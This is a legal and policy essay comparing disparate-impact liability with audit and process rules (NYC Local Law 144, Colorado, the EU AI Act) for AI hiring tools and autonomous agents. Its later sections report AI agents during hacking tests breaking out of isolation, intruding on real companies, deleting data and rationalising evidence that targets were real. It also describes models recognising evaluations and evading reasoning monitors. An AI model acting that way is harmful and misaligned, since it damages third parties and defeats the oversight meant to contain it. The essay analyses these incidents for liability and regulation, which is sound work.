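The government's main policy argument is that disparate-impact liability leads firms to discriminate. According to the executive order, the doctrine creates a nearly irrefutable presumption of discrimination whenever groups fare differently, and firms must balance their results by race to avoid ruinous liability. Justice Antonin Scalia raised a similar concern in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009, writing that the doctrine requires employers to consider the racial results of their policies and to make decisions based on those results.

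Disparate-impact liability does give employers an incentive to manage the ratio of pass rates between groups. Suppose an employer's tool passes 20% of White applicants and 14% of Black applicants. A study to validate the tool would cost $200,000 and might be inconclusive, while adjusting the model until 16% of Black applicants passed would cost $5,000 and satisfy the four-fifths rule. A cautious employer might adjust the model without finding out whether the original was justified. If the original was the better predictor, some applicants would lose a chance because of other people's race. Some vendors design their models around the four-fifths rule, which is evidence that firms do manage this ratio.

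Supporters of the doctrine reply that an unequal result is only the start of a case, because the firm can still justify its practice. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court warned against liability based on statistics alone and required proof that the defendant's policy had caused the disparity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, so the crudest way to equalize results is already illegal. A firm that drops a useless requirement, such as the diploma in *Griggs*, removes a barrier for everyone who could not meet it, including White applicants.

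The cases also contradict the order's description. Plaintiffs lost most of the decisions in Selmi's study, CoreLogic won without having to justify its product, and no payment in the table came close to threatening a company's survival. This does not refute the government's argument, because a firm may change its practices to avoid the cost and publicity of a lawsuit it would have won. But that is a reason to make justification cheaper and more predictable, for example by specifying what a validation study must contain. Abolishing the doctrine would end the pressure to balance results, but also the pressure to check whether a harmful practice serves any purpose.

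The government's argument is stronger against fixed numerical targets like Meta's. While the settlement's oversight lasted, Meta had to meet these targets even if it had a good reason for the original pattern, and its system had to rely on estimates of users' race. That may be acceptable for advertisements, since a person who sees one fewer apartment ad loses little, but a similar target for job offers would be much harder to defend.

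### What private suits and state law can still do

Private suits continue in fields where the law allows them. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that a federal appeals court voted two to one to revive a class action against Navy Federal Credit Union. The plaintiffs allege that its partly automated system for approving mortgages has an unjustified effect on minority applicants. Laquita Oliver and eight others sued in 2024 after CNN reported racial gaps in the lender's approval rates. CNN could calculate those gaps because federal law requires mortgage lenders to publish data on applications, including applicants' race. No comparable public data exist for job applicants or tenants.

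Finding someone to bring a case may become harder. In *CoreLogic*, the Second Circuit dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's own claim because an organisation can't create a right to sue by spending money to oppose a practice. Such groups often have the expertise and patience that an individual tenant lacks. HUD also planned a grant programme change that would have cut off more than 100 private enforcement groups, but a federal judge blocked the plan in August 2026, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026).

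States can replace some of the lost federal enforcement. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations in December 2025. California's employment law supports some of the claims in *Mobley*. The Earnest settlement shows that an attorney general can act under a general consumer protection statute, without needing a law specific to AI.

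The federal changes can still affect state claims. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of college default rates violated the federal credit statute and therefore state law. The CFPB's new rule undermines that allegation for later loans. The state also alleged that the practice was unfair in itself, and that claim does not depend on the federal statute.

The federal government may try to stop the states as well. Executive Order 14281 directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 another order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's law in particular. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. State enforcement can also change after an election, because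 voters in most states elect their own attorney general.

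## What process rules have achieved

Process rules for AI have a much shorter record than disparate-impact law, and most of it comes from one city. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law requiring bias audits, which test how a tool's results differ between groups. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The EU has postponed the main duties in its AI Act until the end of 2027.

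### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgment in hiring or promotion. The employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and the characteristics it will assess.

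The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool sorts candidates, the auditor compares the proportion of each group that the tool selects. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor compares the proportion of each group that scores above the median. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it would be little help with the age claims in *Mobley*.

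The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In a sample audit that the city included in its rules, Native American women have an impact ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool, although applicants could still sue under discrimination law. The auditor could also leave the figure out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

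Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same product, and only the one that gave its scores more weight would need an audit.

An AI agent that rejects applicants by itself should be covered, because the employer relies on nothing else to make that decision. But the rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. If an agent searches for people to hire as supervisors and passes over most of those it finds, the audit probably doesn't have to count the people it passed over, because they haven't applied.

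The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by system, job posting or applicant. Failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation. If each missing notice counted, an employer that failed to notify 4,000 applicants could owe about $2 million, at $500 each. The penalties are therefore not always trivial, but an employer will give them little weight if it doesn't expect the city to find out.

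### How many employers published audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices on employers' websites. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report where the students couldn't find it. It might also have seen bad results and withheld them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law.

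Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours on employers' and auditors' websites and collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had published one, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap suggests widespread violation but doesn't prove it, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

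An employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which removed the earlier results from public view, and the city keeps no central collection of audits.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant start a disparate-impact claim, while an employer that publishes nothing risks only the city's penalty. If an employer thought it had a 1% chance of paying the full $547,500, its expected penalty would be about $5,500 a year. This incentive may also have made the published results look better than those of hiring tools in general. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright's team collected were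 above 0.8.

*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. This helped applicants only if the recruiters who did the work instead were fairer than the tools. Public records don't show whether they were, because no law requires employers to audit their recruiters and publish the results.

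### What an audit can miss

In Gerchick's larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. But 83% of the audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could matter. To find the lowest possible selection rate for a group, they assumed that every applicant with missing data belonged to that group and that the tool had rejected them all:

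lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + x)

In the city's example audit, the tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. The audit leaves out another 250 people because their race or sex is unknown.

| Assumption about the 250 people | Lowest possible rate for Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the specimen | 170/390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
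| All are Black | 170/640 = 26.6% | 0.51 |
| Black applicants are 15% of them, as among people whose race is known | 170/428 = 39.7% | 0.77 |

Even on the milder assumption, the ratio in the city's own example could be below four-fifths. In the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths on the extreme assumption and 28% on the milder one. These percentages do not estimate how many tools discriminate, because the missing applicants might also have fared better than the rest.

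Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit could have shown how the tool treated real applicants.

An employer can also rely on records pooled from other companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the assessment company HireVue that appeared to share results from the same analyses. A job seeker reading one could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Pooling can also conceal disparities in individual jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics.

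Another weakness of the rule for scoring tools is that it measures impact at the median, which employers rarely use as their cut-off. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that group includes 12% of the men and 8% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67, which the audit doesn't have to report.

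### How the city enforced the law

On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites applicants to report employers that skip an audit or a notice. But applicants who received no notice may not know that an employer used a tool, and complaining was difficult even for those who knew.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor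 evidence that employers were complying.

The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. The potential violations involved the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods they used, and how the companies had posted the audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged these cases.

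These 17 findings probably understate the problem across the city. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with public audits, so the sample left out employers that had not published one. But the Comptroller's findings are only potential violations, because nobody has tested them in a tribunal.

The department had not asked for this job. Mayuga (2025) told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had taken an "education-first approach" with businesses. That is a reasonable way to introduce an unfamiliar rule, but two years later the city still knew little about which businesses were breaking it.

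The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to set up a system for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a company that sells these audits, expect enforcement to become more consistent.

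The department has since gained a new commissioner and more money. In May, Levine said in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the highest number in its history. He described actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. In October he presented an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

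WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has a new Research and Analytics Division. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Lawyers evidently expect more enforcement, though mainly because of the commissioner's record in other fields. The council has not closed the gaps in the law itself. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

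### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone much further. It covered software that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful unequal effects as well as deliberate bias.

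Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment each year, and again after any substantial change to the system. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, the data it used, its performance, the risks of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce them. An employer would have had to look for unequal effects by age and disability as well as by race and sex, and take reasonable steps to address them, whereas New York only requires employers to publish their results.

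Businesses objected to the cost, and the legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026. The state replaced it in May 2026, before any of these duties had taken effect. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It keeps duties to tell people when software plays a significant part in an important decision, to explain an unfavourable outcome, and to let them correct wrong data and ask for human review.

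The duties that survived help a person whose record contains a mistake. If a tool confuses an applicant with somebody else, an explanation may reveal the error and a reviewer can correct it. But these duties do not require the employer to compare the tool's results across groups. A tool could reject older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones even if every individual explanation was accurate.

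Nobody ever had to complete an impact assessment under the Act, so the replacement is not evidence that such assessments fail. It does suggest that detailed process rules are politically vulnerable before they take effect. Firms can immediately estimate the cost of the paperwork, while the people the rules would protect from harm don't know who they are.

### The EU AI Act and systems without a fixed purpose

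The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", usually the developer of the finished system. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify and reduce its risks, examine the training data for errors and bias, and write technical documentation. It must also build in automatic logging and design the system so a person can oversee it. After the sale, it must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, so an outside inspector does not normally approve a tool before release.

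The penalties are much larger than New York's. A breach of the high-risk duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

These duties have no enforcement record yet. They were due to apply to hiring, credit and other listed uses in August 2026, but the EU has moved the date to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it has moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which translate the Act's general duties into specific steps, were not ready. A simple ban on a harmful result would avoid this kind of delay, which inspectors cannot fix.

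The delay will also have a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company can therefore avoid some duties by releasing a product early. Agents may lose this exemption sooner than older software because developers update them often, although firms and regulators will probably disagree about which updates are significant.

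The Act's dependence on intended purpose is a deeper problem for agents. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider assesses risks and tests the system for that use and for any misuse it can reasonably foresee. This works well for a program that only grades applicants, but the provider of a general office agent cannot test it thoroughly for every job a customer might give it.

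A provider's duties can fall on the firm least able to perform them. If the provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses and an employer uses the agent for recruitment anyway, the employer legally becomes the provider. It must then document and test a system it did not build, and because of the exclusion, the original provider does not have to hand over its technical documentation.

The law is less clear when an agent changes what it is used for. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to clear a backlog of messages. The agent finds 300 job applications among them, ranks the applicants and replies to the best 20. Neither the provider nor the manager intended to run a hiring system. Making the employer responsible as a provider would impose months of preparatory work for a use that the employer learned about afterwards, but otherwise the applicants would lose the protection the Act was meant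 to give them.

Rules for agents could instead depend on permissions. An agent that can open applicants' files or send rejections would need the safeguards for hiring, however it was marketed. Employers grant these permissions before the agent starts, so they would know their duties in time to comply. But broad access to email includes access to almost everything, so a strict version of the rule would classify nearly every office agent as high-risk.

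Human oversight is also difficult when an agent works quickly. The Act requires that the people in charge be able to understand and override the system's output, and to stop the system. If an agent takes 600 steps a day and a person needs a minute to check each, checking them all takes ten hours. The employer has to choose which steps to check, and the Act gives little guidance on how.

### Testing before release

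Testing is the most promising process rule for agents because it can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

Finding rare faults takes many tests. If an agent does serious damage once in 10,000 tasks, a tester would need about 30,000 realistic trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A deployer that ran a million tasks a year would see about 100 such incidents. Software makes 30,000 trials feasible, but they cover only the situations that the tester has thought to include.

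The model may also recognise the test. Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, such as an implausibly convenient password or a company with no history, and change its behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), the company's report on its safety tests of the model, found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. These signs do not prove that the model behaved better because it recognised the test, but they make a good result harder to interpret.

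An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test could be approved even though it fails too often in real use. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks, and a regulator allows 1%. In testing, the agent recognises 60% of the tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It misbehaves in 2% of the other 40%, so the tester records a failure rate of 0.8% and approves the agent. Running more trials would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. This could happen without the agent trying to deceive anyone, because training could have made it more careful in situations that resemble its training exercises, as tests often do.

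Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real tasks. They can also release an agent to a few customers with limited permissions and compare its behaviour there with its test results. In the example, a failure rate of 2% in use against 0.8% in testing would be a clear warning. This makes the duty to monitor an agent after release at least as important as testing. Monitoring has limits too. The same system card found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a regulator should want records of what an agent did as well as what it wrote about its plans.

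### Which faults better enforcement could fix

Process rules can do things that lawsuits cannot, so New York's poor results don't settle the case against them. A regulator can demand an audit before an employer rejects any applicants, and doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. Not having to wait matters most for harms that people seldom notice, such as biased screening.

Process rules also create evidence that would not otherwise exist, or that a firm could keep secret. In *Mobley*, by Gafni's account, Workday claimed no privilege over an audit that existed because of Local Law 144. One audit of one tool is a modest benefit, but even a badly enforced law produced it, and the plaintiffs had spent years in court trying to get anything comparable.

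Some of New York's failures were plainly in enforcement, and money and staff can fix them. A competent hotline would have delivered the complaints, and trained reviewers would have noticed more than one problem among 32 companies.

Better enforcement would do less to stop employers from wrongly exempting themselves. An inspector who suspects an employer has to establish how much weight its recruiters gave to a score, and the recruiters may not know themselves. The law could instead require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short declaration, including its reasons if it believes it is exempt. The AI Act similarly requires providers to document their reasoning if they consider a system in a listed field not to be high-risk. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public collection of audits that keeps old reports and lists the tool's version number on each. These changes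 would end much of the null compliance that Wright's students encountered, at little cost to employers.

Whether to add a pass mark is a harder choice. If the city banned tools with an impact ratio below 0.8, employers could no longer comply by publishing a bad result. But the audit would become an outcome rule with a fixed target, and employers would have the incentive to balance results by race that the federal government complains about. They would also have more reason to choose favorable data. A milder rule could require an employer with a low ratio to explain it and look for a fairer tool.

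Other problems would remain even with a well-funded regulator and a carefully drafted law. The required test may measure the wrong thing, as the median does when an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants. It also covers the system only as it was on the day of the test. An annual audit may be adequate for a scoring model that stays the same all year. But if a recruiting agent receives a new model in March and access to a professional network in June, an audit from January no longer describes the system in use, even if the employer has followed every required step.

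## Testing both approaches on agents that broke into outside systems

Some of the best-documented harm from AI agents in 2026 came from safety tests. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack, often with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a mock company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. They turn off the filters that restrict customers so they can see what the model can do unfiltered. During tests like these, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies. These agents chose their own steps for hours or days, whereas the tools in the hiring cases scored and sorted people, so the break-ins are better evidence of how well each kind of rule works for autonomous agents.

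### What went wrong in the tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents with the same cause. An outside firm had built the exercises, and the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
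|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away as features of a simulation |
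| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It was published in July, before Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case. The September assessment also blames the models, concluding that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic showed each result from Mythos 5's run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged this in its written reasoning about 1% of the time.

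Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's exercises, also ran the test in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google said that Gemini guessed or found login details and stopped each time it identified the company as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Meta said in August that its incident did not involve an escape from the test environment or a sophisticated attack.

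According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service during a hacking test in July to reach the internet, where they looked for material that would help them with their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had shared commands and stolen credentials on a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

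### What a victim could recover

Hugging Face probably suffered the largest loss. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Its provable costs would mainly be staff time spent investigating, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials.

Victims with smaller losses may have no claim worth bringing. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations it then knew its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Suppose one of them paid an engineer $100 an hour for 24 hours' work to check its systems and change its passwords. Its loss would be $2,400, but a private claim under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year.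 California's computer-crime law has no such minimum, but few lawyers would take a case worth $2,400.

The defendant is easier to identify here than in most cases about agents, because the developer was also running the agent for its own purposes. Irregular might share liability for the Claude and Gemini incidents. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and the two companies could argue about their shares after paying the victim.

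A negligence claim would have good evidence of fault, but the kind of loss could be a problem. Anyone who sets an agent to hack can foresee that it might hack the wrong target, and Anthropic's July account lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents, such as checking every route to the internet and watching the logs as the tests ran. But American negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial harm. For example, in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost because of a leak. Deleted records might count as damaged property, but an engineer's wages probably would not.

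Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also fits imperfectly. Running hundreds of hacking agents without filters is uncommon, but the leading modern summary of the doctrine also requires a serious risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Nobody was physically hurt in the Claude incidents, and Anthropic says proper isolation would have prevented them. OpenAI's case comes closer to meeting the requirement that the risk remain despite reasonable care, because its agents defeated the isolation it had.

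### Proving knowledge or intent

The rule about financial loss does not apply to computer-crime laws, but most of these laws require a guilty state of mind. A lawsuit against OpenAI may be the first to settle how that requirement applies to an agent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed it in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST is seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering systems without authorisation, and not damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit".

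LASST says it can sue because the hack forced it to divert staff and money. The Second Circuit rejected a similar argument from the housing centre in *CoreLogic*. But California's supreme court accepted a version of it in 2023 under the state's unfair-competition law. LASST is using the same law, so it has a reasonable chance of establishing its right to sue.

The harder question is whether OpenAI acted knowingly. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that California's law applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system or causes someone else to enter it. LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove knowledge.

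Its best evidence is OpenAI's own timeline. On 26 May a team at the company saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using an internal service to move around the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

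The complaint therefore has some basis for alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", the phrase used in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But knowing that agents had escaped their limits is different from knowing that they would enter Hugging Face. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. On these facts, recklessness looks easier to prove than knowledge. A claim that Anthropic acted knowingly would be weaker still, because the company did not know that the connection was open.

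Anthropic's experiments suggest that it would be unreliable for a court to look instead at what the model knew. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact counts as knowing it only if they believe it is highly probable. When Anthropic paused a replay of the Mythos 5 run and asked the model for the chance that the target was real, its estimate was 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it revised the estimate to between 1% and 2%. Judged by those answers, a person would not have had the required belief.

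Yet the model's stated belief had little effect on its actions. When Anthropic replayed one point in the run with added evidence that the target was real, the model said it was real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took the harmful action in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. The model abandoned that line of attack only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

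If liability depended on what a model wrote about its beliefs, a developer would face less liability if its model wrote reassuring things. This supports Ayres and Balkin's view that software should be judged by objective standards. The Mythos 5 model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email account. A reasonable person would have stopped to check whether that was part of the exercise, whatever they believed about the internet connection.

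State investigators may not need to prove intent to hack. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls broke consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Investigating whether a company's controls matched its promises is much closer to enforcing a process rule than to punishing a crime.

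Intent could also become an issue again if LASST wins. LASST wants a court order that would act as an outcome rule without damages, so the size of the next victim's loss would not matter. But California courts generally need proof that a company wilfully disobeyed an order before they can punish it for contempt, and OpenAI could again say that it never meant its agents to break in.

### Which required steps would have helped

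No single requirement would have dealt with all the incidents.

| Requirement | Claude incidents | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the test from the internet | Would have prevented them | OpenAI had isolated the test, and the agents broke out |
| Monitor the agents and stop the test when they break limits | Anthropic's new live monitors would have caught this behaviour | Alerts worked in June and July, but OpenAI first let the test continue and later resumed it |
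| Report incidents promptly | Could not have helped until somebody noticed | A report in May or June might have led an outsider to ask why tests were continuing |

Under a rule that only required isolation, OpenAI would have had a clean record until July. A rule specifying when to stop, for example after any unexplained contact with an outside system, would have been more useful in that case. Such a rule costs money because agents often do odd things, most of them harmless, but it would not have depended on the judgment of whoever was on call on 27 June.

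Monitoring rules need similar care. Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A company could still have passed an inspection by installing and documenting that monitor.

The best evidence for mandatory reporting is how Anthropic found its incidents. It began looking two days after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, and by the next day it had found three among 141,006 test runs. It found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, only in August, while assembling records for an outside reviewer. The same faulty exercises had affected several laboratories, so one early report to a regulator could have warned the others.

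No law clearly required any of these steps. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's incident might qualify, but one in which a model used an open connection probably would not. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it largely exempts research and testing before release. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that lost the data to notify people, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the breach.

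Process rules, including the AI Act, tend to require evaluations such as hacking tests. This is awkward for their supporters, because a developer that had skipped the tests would have harmed nobody in this way. The tests are still worth doing, since customers and criminals would otherwise discover the same abilities later. But a law that requires a dangerous test should also specify how to contain it.

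### How break-ins differ from biased hiring

| Question | Biased hiring tool | Break-in by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What reveals the harm? | Statistics on many applicants | The record of one run |
| Does the defendant's state of mind matter? | Not for disparate impact | Yes, under most computer-crime laws |
| Who holds the evidence? | The vendor and hundreds of employers | Mostly the developer |
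| What can the defendant say in justification? | The tool predicts performance | The test needed to be realistic |
| How large is the loss? | A lost chance of a job, multiplied by many people | Usually small, but possibly enormous |

Harm is much easier to prove after a break-in than in an age discrimination case. Investigators can use logs to trace which action opened which account, and they don't have to choose a comparison group or guess applicants' ages. A single victim can have a complete case, unlike a single rejected applicant.

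Justification is easier to judge as well. No developer needs to enter a stranger's database, and an isolated copy of a network is an obvious safer alternative. Developers do have some defence, because a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do on the real internet. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But an organisation that wants a realistic test can ask real companies for permission to test on their systems.

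The evidence is better than in the hiring cases mainly because the companies chose to disclose it. Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, while Workday's bias tests remain privileged. Google, however, told the three companies that Gemini had entered their systems but did not tell the public. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* notes that a newspaper broke the story four months after the event. Voluntary disclosure may also become rarer. LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of the test, and if the suit succeeds, lawyers at other companies will probably want to disclose less. Privilege creates the same trade-off for bias tests. A legal duty to report would reduce it by penalizing companies that stay silent.

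### Harm too large to compensate

The break-ins did limited damage partly because the agents were only trying to finish their exercises. A more capable agent with similar habits might disable hospitals or payment systems. Liability and process rules would both struggle, for different reasons, to deal with a loss too large for any company to pay.

Suppose weak controls on hacking tests create a 20% chance each year of a break-in costing $50,000 and a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $10,000 a year from small break-ins and $5 billion a year from disasters. A developer worth $500 billion could pay at most a tenth of the larger loss, so it expects to pay about $500 million a year. Better controls that cost $1 billion a year and halved both risks would prevent about $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. But they would reduce the developer's expected payments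 by only about $250 million a year, so liability alone would not make them worth buying, and damages paid after a disaster could not compensate anyone who died.

Gabriel Weil's answer is to award punitive damages after a smaller accident that reveals the larger risk, which seems designed for incidents like these. To make up for all the missing deterrence, the developer would have to pay about $22.5 billion for each small break-in in the example, which it could afford. But that is 450,000 times the victim's loss, and the figure depends on an uncertain estimate of the chance of disaster, as does the award in Weil's own example.

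Nobody can estimate that probability from experience. Three years without a disaster would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 63% a year. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. Someone applying disparate-impact law can at least count the people a tool rejected, but here a rule-maker has to rely on evidence about how the developer builds, tests and monitors its models.

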